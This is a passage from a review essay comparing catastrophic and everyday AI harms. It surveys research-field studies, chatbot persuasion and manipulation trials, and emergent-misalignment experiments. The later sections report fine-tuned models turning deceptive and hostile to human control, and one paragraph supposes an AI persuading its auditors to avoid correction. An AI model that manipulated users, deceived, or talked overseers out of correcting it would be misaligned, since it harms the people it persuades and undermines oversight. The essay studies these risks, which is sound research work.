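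Other problems belong almost entirely to one field. Only ethics researchers give much attention to racial disparity, facial recognition, software that manages workers, or people who cannot appeal an automated decision, and few others involve affected people in a system's design. Safety researchers are nearly alone in studying catastrophic risk, systems that improve themselves, collusion between AI agents, and models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached an answer. About a fifth of disengaged papers deal with technical robustness, or making models resistant to attack, but none of the 59 papers that bridge the two fields does.

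Two harms can share a research problem without sharing a cause. Doctors use X-rays to look for both broken ribs and pneumonia, but that is no evidence about whether one leads to the other. Interpretability may likewise be useful against both biased lending and a deceptive AI system even if the two have nothing else in common.

The overlap is better evidence about remedies, though some of that evidence is discouraging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier work in which methods for reducing toxic speech made language models more biased against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that it is harder to make a model's training both robust and private than to achieve either alone. A safeguard against one harm can therefore make another worse, and the two fields would need to share their findings to learn when this happens.

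### The argument that the line depends on whose harm counts

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, give a political explanation of why some harms count as catastrophes and others as bias. They take it from Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white, middle-class man, as if he represented all of humanity. Wynter called this the overrepresentation of "Man". This made everyone else a lesser kind of human, which helped Europeans justify slavery and colonialism.

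Silva and Oduro apply this to AI safety, whose researchers promise to protect humanity. In their view, safety researchers count a harm as catastrophic if it would affect the people who represent humanity in this picture, and treat harm to Black people as bias however severe it is. They quote Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in an interview about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once everyone was extinct, the other issues would "cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed and is "not drawn by severity".

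Part of this argument needs no data, since a threshold based on the number of victims can exclude even the destruction of an entire people. Extinction would kill every minority too, so anyone who cares about Black people has reason to prevent it. That is a good reason to call extinction a catastrophe, but it doesn't justify withholding the word from the destruction of one people.

To test the idea, Silva and Oduro derived three predictions from Wynter and stated which results would contradict them. They predicted that research on racial harm would be absent from the conferences where safety research appears, that safety researchers would rely on measurements of models instead of evidence from people, and that researchers would describe racial harm as bias, not as a safety problem.

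Silva and Oduro had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking the 1,213 ethics papers that year. Only 11.3% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers used evidence from studies of people, and even fewer used evidence from deployed systems or audits. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. They say all three predictions held.

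They also found little research on catastrophe. Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems that might resist control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended.

### What the definitions build in

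The gap between 11% and 78% depends heavily on how Silva and Oduro defined their terms. They defined ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, so we would expect most ethics papers to mention such harms. They also told the model not to count catastrophic risk on its own as harm to people, so an abstract that warned only that AI might kill everyone would be counted as mentioning no harm to people.

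Silva and Oduro's rules also assigned papers on social bias in language models to ethics unless they treated bias mainly as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro admit that the finding that race research belongs to ethics is "partly true by construction", and in response they offer three measures that they say do not depend on the label.

How often safety papers mention race depends on how papers are labelled. The labelling rules put most studies of racial bias under ethics, so finding only eight among the safety papers is unsurprising.

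The words researchers use for racial harm make a better test. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers with a substantial focus on race, and only three described the harm in safety terms. The model that classified the wording had each paper's label in its input, so the test wasn't blind, though a second model's classifications mostly matched. But "bias" and "discrimination" are the ordinary words for racial harm, and an author who uses them may still think the harm is grave. The most telling cases are papers that described a harm as an ethics problem even though a safety measure caused it. These papers found that toxic-speech filters and training meant to make models safer harmed speakers of African American English.

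The third measure, where race research appears, depends least on the definition of safety. The three ethics conferences publish 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of those that focus on race. About 8% of papers at the ethics conferences focus on race, compared with fewer than 0.2% elsewhere. This difference is large, even allowing for Silva and Oduro having looked for race only in papers they had already classed as ethics or safety. It is also what one would expect if researchers send their work to conferences set up to publish it.

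Silva and Oduro did not measure severity, so their measures cannot rule it out as the basis for the division. Testing this would require comparing equally severe harms to different groups of people to see whether researchers classified them differently. Their conclusion also faces a problem if only 1.3% of safety papers concern catastrophe. In that case, the division between safety and ethics papers is different from the division between catastrophe and bias, and counting papers on each side of the first is weak evidence about the second. The 1.3% figure may also be too low, since a researcher who studies interpretability to catch a deceptive system might not say so in the abstract.

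The definition of safety also varies widely between studies. Silva and Oduro matched their papers with those of Roytburg and Miller. Of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro had put only 27% in their own safety category and most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. The two pairs agreed on 81% of ethics papers. This much disagreement about what counts as safety research makes it hard to use the category to locate a boundary between harms.

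Laws and company frameworks are a better test of the argument because their criteria are explicit. Silva and Oduro seem right that severity alone does not decide which harms such rules cover. California's law, for instance, also depends on how a harm comes about, but not on who the victims are. A rule that ignores the victims' identity can still affect groups unequally if it leaves out the ways Black people are most often harmed. This weaker version of the argument is plausible, but it needs evidence about who suffers which harms.

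### A catalogue with no catastrophic category

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a growing collection at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), combines many published lists of AI risks. If catastrophes formed a natural group, one might expect them to end up together in it. Its fourth version held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, some of which cover only catastrophes, while others come from everyday failures. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists one framework for six catastrophic risks and another based on 499 publicly reported incidents.

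One of the two ways Slattery and colleagues sort the risks is by cause. They record whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether on purpose, and whether before or after the system's release. The most common combination, 18% of the risks they could classify, is a human acting on purpose after release. This combination would include both a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a pathogen and a scammer who uses one to write emails, so the causal labels do not separate catastrophes from everyday harms. But the labels are very coarse, and two harms can share all three without having much else in common.

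The other way to sort harms is by subject, into seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. None is devoted to catastrophes, but the descriptions of two subdomains mention mass harm. One covers cyberattacks and weapons, and the other covers AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The four borderline harms are scattered across the subdomains, and the table lists the best fits for each.

| Borderline harm | Closest subdomains | Domains |
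|---|---|---|
| Mass persuasion | Disinformation and influence at scale; dangerous capabilities | Malicious actors and misuse; AI system safety, failures and limitations |
| Epistemic degradation | False information; loss of consensus reality | Misinformation |
| Biased decisions at scale | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance across groups | Discrimination and toxicity |
| Gradual disempowerment | Loss of human agency; power centralisation; devaluation of human effort | Human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm |

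The lack of a category for catastrophe is weaker evidence against a boundary between catastrophic and everyday harms than it seems. Slattery and colleagues began with a 2022 classification of language model risks, which had six areas and none for catastrophe, and changed it whenever a risk did not fit. Had they begun with a list of catastrophes, they might have kept a category for them. They also did not record how severe or likely each risk was, or how risks affect one another. A classification by subject would not put the most severe risks in a category of their own, however many it included.

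*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) later added the missing information about severity. It reports a survey of 272 experts, who each rated those of the 24 kinds of risk they knew about. For 18 of the 24, including false information (12.8%), the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years was above 10% if nobody took new precautions. With sensible precautions, the estimated chance was still at least 5% for every kind. On these estimates, catastrophe is the worst outcome of almost every kind of risk rather than a separate kind.

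The result depends on a low threshold. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. Since $100 billion is about $12.50 per person worldwide, an expert could call false information catastrophic without expecting it to kill anyone. A threshold based only on deaths might have produced a much shorter list.

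### Separate fields and related harms

Studies of papers show that AI safety and ethics research are fairly separate institutionally. Researchers in the two fields mostly write with their own colleagues, seldom discuss each other's arguments, and publish work on race mainly at ethics conferences. But this separation can't show that the harms they study are separate. Heart and cancer specialists also have their own journals and conferences, yet researchers who followed smokers found that smoking causes both heart disease and cancer.

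## Experiments on persuasion and belief

Mass persuasion and epistemic degradation are the borderline harms that researchers can most easily test on people. They ask participants what they think, randomly assign some of them to talk to a persuasive chatbot, and then ask everyone again. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups shows the chatbot's effect. Such trials are better evidence about cause than scenarios or counts of papers, but they only measure effects on individuals over a few minutes or months. Estimating the effect on a whole society requires a calculation that uses some inputs from outside the trials.

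### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes to one of 19 language models that argued for it, and rated it again. The arguments covered 707 issues. On average, people who had these conversations moved 9.4 points further towards the opinion than the control group did. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who had disagreed at the start.

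Using personal information to tailor AI's arguments to each voter, which many people fear, added less than half a point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added about 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

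The researchers also built a second model that predicted which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with one version of GPT-4o. People can run models of that size on a laptop, where developers can't monitor their use.

Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and talking to GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in two American studies that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two teams' findings broadly agree on tailoring but differ on conversation.

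Chatbots have moved American voters' views of presidential candidates less than their views on issues. Before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, as reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Support moved by two or three points out of 100. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, which AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign ads.

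A two-point shift on such a scale may not change any votes. A referee pointed out in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. But Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among those who had talked to a chatbot supporting her, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who had talked to one supporting him. In a similar trial before Canada's 2025 election, the rises were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. When the researchers told the chatbot supporting Poilievre not to use facts, its effect fell to 2.5 points.

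Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on British opinions remained after a month. In the American trial, Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the change in support for the candidates remained more than a month later, or a quarter if everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their old view. They based this estimate on the relationship between each person's immediate and later changes. Directly comparing the two groups at follow-up gave less certain results. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 points more likely to choose her than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one, but the corresponding difference for Trump had disappeared.

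### Chatbots against debaters, canvassers and advertisements

A persuasive chatbot adds little to the dangers of politics if a good campaigner can persuade people just as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading models with people in 18,978 typed conversations. The AI systems moved opinions by about 12.9 points, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary online workers. The debaters included four world champions, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and could win £1,000.

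The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half to write, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems' advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. So the systems seem to win by giving readers more claims, and their advantage may be much smaller in speech or with people who stop reading after two sentences.

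In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it covers a much longer period than earlier follow-ups. It suggests that the effect of a single conversation mostly wears off within a year.

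Chatbots have also become more persuasive than campaign advertisements, at least among people who pay attention to both. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found older models about as persuasive as real ads. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an ad. Telling models to use information did not make all of them more persuasive, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

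Persuasion matters more when it changes what people do than when it changes only their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults in total, in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed the most minds were not the ones that won the most signatures. The changes in opinion came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, while the added signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign might therefore gain more from getting its own supporters to vote than from converting its opponents, and a trial that measured only opinions would not detect this.

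These results also give some idea of how far the models were from OpenAI's old Critical threshold, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. In the contest with debaters, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system. That is a large share for one conversation, but it falls short of almost everyone, and changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. Researchers have also tested actions that require little, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus.

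### False claims and manipulative tactics

The most persuasive chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments were also less accurate. An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. Under the most persuasive conditions, it contained 22.1, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. People are also bad at noticing falsehoods. In the 2026 contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match) between how inaccurate a persuader was and whether the listener thought the persuader had lied.

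Remedies for everyday harm may not prevent mass persuasion. Replacing a chatbot's false claims with true ones would fix a content harm, and people would vote on better information. But the chatbot would probably remain about as persuasive, so whoever controlled it would keep most of their influence.

Removing manipulative language might not reduce that influence much either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement with the model, which was secretly trying to steer their choice. A control group read cards that leaned one way. The researchers told the model to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency with some participants, while with others they gave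 it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for such tactics, and 8.8% did when they hadn't. Yet the two sets of instructions changed people's policy views about equally, and both changed them more than the cards did. Manipulative instructions had more effect, however, on some choices about money and health. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so findings from the many trials on British and American participants may not apply everywhere.

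Akbulut and colleagues suggest that low-level harms to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. Their experiment could not test this because, for ethical reasons, they used fictional investment funds and supplements, and participants risked only a small bonus.

AI persuasion can also make beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Chatbots can talk people into conspiracy theories too, so whether they make beliefs more or less accurate depends on who gives them instructions.

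A short lesson about AI offers some protection from political persuasion by AI, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). It would be useful to know whether people who take such a lesson also resist a chatbot that is correcting a real mistake.

### Flattery, lost skill and sameness

In persuasion trials, researchers instruct the chatbot to push a particular view. Epistemic degradation doesn't require such an instruction, because a chatbot could weaken people's judgement just by being pleasant to use. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested the effects of a chatbot flattering people about their part in a conflict. Flattery raised their ratings of how right they were by 1.08 points and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 0.53 points. They also trusted the flattering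 chatbot more, thought its answers were better, and were 0.51 points more inclined to use it again. The effect on feeling right was larger among people who already thought well of AI.

For each user, the harm from a flattering chatbot is an everyday one, perhaps an apology never made. But it could spread more easily than political persuasion, because people return to a flattering chatbot by choice, whereas a campaign has to find people willing to argue with its chatbot. A company that trains its models on users' ratings may also make them more flattering without meaning to.

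People may also lose skills, or never acquire them. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

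This supports the worry that AI can improve people's work while weakening their own ability. But it isn't evidence for the tipping points in the models of human skill, because the researchers did not test how quickly the students could catch up. The success of the hints suggests that better design can prevent much of the damage.

The evidence on whether AI narrows the range of people's ideas comes from fiction. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative and better written, but those stories were roughly a tenth more similar to one another. If political opinions converged in the same way, a society might consider fewer solutions to its problems. However, stories are weak evidence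 about opinions, because writers can borrow a plot without changing what they believe.

The writers also had no reason to complain, since each got a better story. The loss was visible only when someone compared the stories with one another. Any test based on how badly a harm affects each victim would miss a harm like this, and so would adding up individual harms.

### From one person to an election

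For political persuasion, a simple calculation leads from an effect on individuals to an effect on an election:

shift in the vote = effect on each person × share of voters reached × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a conversation makes people three percentage points more likely to vote for a candidate, the campaign reaches 20% of voters, and 40% of the effect lasts until election day. The candidate gains 3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24 points, or 24,000 votes out of ten million. If all those votes come from the main rival, the margin between the two shifts by twice as much, 0.48 points.

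The inputs vary across the table. The 0.9% reach comes from a real advertising test, while the 20% and 50% figures are assumptions. The 40% that lasts in the Canadian example is also an assumption, because it comes from other trials.

| Example | Effect (points) | Share reached | Share that lasts | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 3 | 20% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Same, on the eve of the vote | 3 | 20% | 100% | 0.60 |
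| Votes for Harris, reach of an online ad | 2.1 | 0.9% | 37% | 0.007 |
| Immigration policy, reach of an online ad | 13 | 0.9% | 38% | 0.04 |
| Votes for Poilievre | 7.2 | 20% | 40% | 0.58 |
| British policy opinions after five to ten months | 12.9 | 20% | 14.7% | 0.38 |
| Most persuasive set-up | 15.9 | 50% | 40% | 3.2 |

The policy rows count a change of opinion as a change of vote, so their figures are probably too high. Voters may agree with a chatbot about immigration and still choose the same party as before.

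Reach makes the biggest difference, because nearly all the participants in these trials were paid to talk to a chatbot, and few voters would otherwise seek out one that disagrees with them. In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues ran an ad on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 wrote the chatbot at least two messages. If the same ad reached 130 million American adults, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, on the researchers' assumptions, 57,000 votes.

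One study put the cost of persuading a voter by chatbot at $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary ads. The comparison assumes that ads are 1% as effective in real life as in a survey, while chatbots keep their full effect. The median expert consulted for the study thought ads would keep about 14% of their effect, which would lower their cost to around $7 per vote. Ads may therefore still be cheaper.

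Persuasion could reach many more people if it came from chatbots they already use. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. A developer that tilted its model's answers would not need to advertise to reach them. A slight tilt would presumably change people's views less than an open attempt to persuade them, but none of the trials in the table measured the effect of a slight tilt.

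The share of the effect that lasts matters less for elections, where a campaign can hold its conversations just before the vote, than for long-term changes in belief. Suppose someone has a conversation every month that shifts their belief by 3 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives to the next month. The total just after each conversation rises from 3 points to 4.2, then 4.68, and levels off at 5. As in the toy model of resilience, the effect of steady pressure is limited if people recover between rounds. Nobody has shown that repeated conversations add up this way. People might get bored with the chatbot, or come to trust it more.

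Rival campaigns would also cancel some of the effect. If one party reached 20% of voters and its opponent reached 15% with an equally good chatbot, the net shift in the starting example would fall from 0.24 points to 0.06. Participants in the trials usually heard from one chatbot, and no opponent answered it. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them.

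Even so, small shifts can change who governs. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million, or about 0.009%. Even the 0.007-point shift in the table could have reversed that result if the votes had come from Bush. Few elections are that close. In Poland's 2025 presidential run-off, Karol Nawrocki beat Rafał Trzaskowski by 50.89% to 49.11%, so Trzaskowski needed another 0.89 points. If his campaign's messages moved voters by three points and 40% of that effect lasted, the campaign would have had to reach 74% of voters while Nawrocki's reached none. With an effect as large as Poilievre's chatbot had, it would have had to reach 31%.

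Mass persuasion therefore does change kind with scale, because its harm comes from crossing a threshold set by the electoral system. The same 0.24 points decides a few elections and makes no difference in most. Lost hours or mosquito bites might also change kind with scale, but only by adding up millions of tiny injuries, whereas many of the people persuaded may not have been injured at all.

### What more a catastrophe would require

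A stolen election would become a catastrophe only if the new government did something its successors could not undo, such as ending honest elections, and courts, officials and protesters failed to stop it. The trials provide no evidence about any of these steps. A scandal or a rival's bigger budget could also tip a close election, so on this evidence AI persuasion is one of many risk factors, in Ord's sense, for catastrophe.

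AI persuasion would be a more serious harm if it always pushed people in the same direction. Hackenburg and colleagues describe how a company that supplied persuasive AI to every party could gain influence by deciding which positions its models would argue for. That advantage might last for many elections, whereas ordinary political advantages tend to change hands. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer opponents, so power would not necessarily become more concentrated.

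Persuasion could also contribute to a catastrophe without reaching many people. An AI system that wanted to avoid correction might need to persuade only the few staff who audit it, and neither advertising costs nor rival campaigns would limit it much. The trials are weak evidence about this case, because their participants were mostly members of the public with no special knowledge of the subject, while an auditor who expected deception could take time to check the system's claims. But the experiments with debaters suggest that limiting how much the system can write, and how fast, would be an easy precaution.

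Epistemic degradation is harder to extrapolate from experiments to a whole society because it has no single measurable outcome like an election result. Researchers can count false claims or compare exam marks, but nobody knows how much confusion a society can tolerate before it can no longer correct its mistakes. The persuasive effect of a single conversation tends to fade over several months, which is mildly encouraging. This may be partly because people go back to reading newspapers and talking to friends and colleagues who have not had the same conversation.

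If most of those people also relied on chatbots, recovery might be slower, and a randomised trial of individuals would have trouble detecting the slowdown. Such a trial compares people who live in the same society, so any damage that chatbots had already done to the society as a whole would affect both groups and would not show up as a difference between them.

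## Experiments on shared causes inside AI models

Everyday and catastrophic harms might both come from the same flaw in a model. If the flaw that makes a chatbot give dangerous medical advice also makes it favour AIs ruling people, fixing it might reduce both harms. Researchers can test this more directly than effects on a whole society, because they can retrain a copy of a model and compare its answers with the original's.

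### From insecure code to hostile answers

The main evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, usually to make it better at one task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. The sample answers contained security flaws that users hadn't asked for and weren't told about. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also sometimes responded to innocuous questions unrelated to programming by saying that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology or giving blatantly illegal advice.

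A second AI model judged 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to eight selected questions to be misaligned, meaning roughly harmful or hostile to people. It judged none of the original GPT-4o's answers to be misaligned. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

They also trained three kinds of control model. One learned from secure code, another from examples of obeying harmful requests, and the third from the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for purposes such as teaching a class. None of the controls became hostile in the same way. Since the third kind had seen identical code, Betley and colleagues think the hostility depends on the intent the answers imply. Slipping a security flaw into a stranger's program suggests malice, but supplying one on request for a class doesn't.

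Programming is one of many subjects that can produce the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Wrong answers in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, and more so than insecure code had.

### A "bad character" inside the model

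To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into about two million components, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They looked for components that had become more active after the bad training. The most influential one was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening this component made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

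Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. A malicious character would give bad advice about cars, so training on bad car advice strengthens that character, including the rest of its behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the likely origin of such components and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This may be why the same model gives bad medical advice and talks of ruling humanity, since villains in fiction often do both.

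Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, located patterns of activity linked to a reckless character in a model before it had any bad training. Blocking these patterns throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random patterns made no difference. But blocking the reckless patterns also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the result doesn't show that one can remove the bad character and keep the rest. Different fine-tuned versions of a model also seem to share some machinery. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the locations of attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, by their role in misaligned answers. Three of the top five locations were the same in every fine-tuned version.

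In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of a general bad character. They found that misalignment faded as questions became less similar to the training examples in the original model's internal representation. Examples written as advice produced significantly more misalignment than examples with the same content written as code. The internal changes from training on bad medical advice closely resembled those from bad financial advice, but hardly resembled those from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code pattern from a model that had learned bad medical advice made the model more misaligned.

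This dispute matters more for fixing the harms than for explaining their cause. Even if Li and colleagues are right, one small set of bad examples can still produce several kinds of harm, so those harms share a source in the training data. But if different data create different internal patterns, developers may need a separate fix for each pattern.

### Replications and corrections

The effect is less common than the early rates suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known 20% rate came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for showing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of twelve open models they trained on insecure code, only two, both very large, became misaligned in both training runs.

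The rates of misaligned answers also depend on how researchers score them. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A low rate may therefore reflect unusual training of any kind.

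Nadaf's results raise a further problem for the explanation based on intent. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned free-form answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the code presented as educational. The control that supports the explanation therefore did not show lower misalignment, though this result comes from only one fairly small model.

### Which harms rise together

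The most useful study for separability is *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), because it measured discrimination and hostility to human control separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen sets of bad examples and tested each for eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out questions on the training topic. They also trained control models on good answers, nearly always to the same questions.

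The table gives the average changes. A score of 0 means no change from the original model, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. A score of 0.25 means training closed a quarter of the gap between the original rate and 100%.

| Behaviour | After bad examples | After good examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| False statements | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
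| Hostility to human control | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Abuse | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Dangerous content | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Flattery | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.04 | −0.02 |

The questions about human control covered topics such as gaining power and escaping oversight. Hostility to human control and discrimination rose by almost the same amount, and neither rose in the experimental controls. In Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, discriminatory answers rose from about 12% to just over 40%, and answers hostile to human control rose from roughly zero to 35%. This is good evidence that the same training can produce both discrimination and hostility to human control.

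It is less clear whether these behaviours share a mechanism inside the model. Domingues and colleagues found that 77.5% of the variation lay along a single dimension on which all eight behaviours rose together. But they had first removed the differences between training sets, so the remaining variation was largely between models, and some models respond more to fine-tuning than others. One of the eight models got much worse on nearly everything, and another barely changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method was applied to only part of it. Comparing such models would make the behaviours seem to rise together even if each had its own cause.

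Before any bad training, the original models gave discriminatory answers 2% to 17% of the time but answers hostile to human control less than 1% of the time, which is also evidence for separation. Ordinary bias evidently doesn't require a villainous character. A bank's scoring model, which produces only a number, presumably has no such character for training to strengthen. So a shared cause in chatbots would be weak evidence about why simpler automated systems make biased decisions.

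Some effects stay fairly narrow even in chatbots. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors.

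Help with weapons of mass destruction rose least. The exact figure is doubtful because the judges were weakest on these answers, agreeing poorly with a human who checked about twenty of them. Other experiments also suggest that hostility and obedience to dangerous requests can occur separately. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, whereas their controls trained to obey such requests did so without becoming hostile in general. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports little change on a standard test of harmful requests. The separation isn't complete, since Domingues and colleagues found a moderate rise in dangerous content.

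### What a model can do and what it tends to do

These experiments mostly change a model's tendencies (what it usually does when it has a choice of answers) rather than its capabilities (what it could do if someone got it to try). Training a model on bad car advice can change how it answers a question about marriage, but it doesn't teach the model how to make a pathogen.

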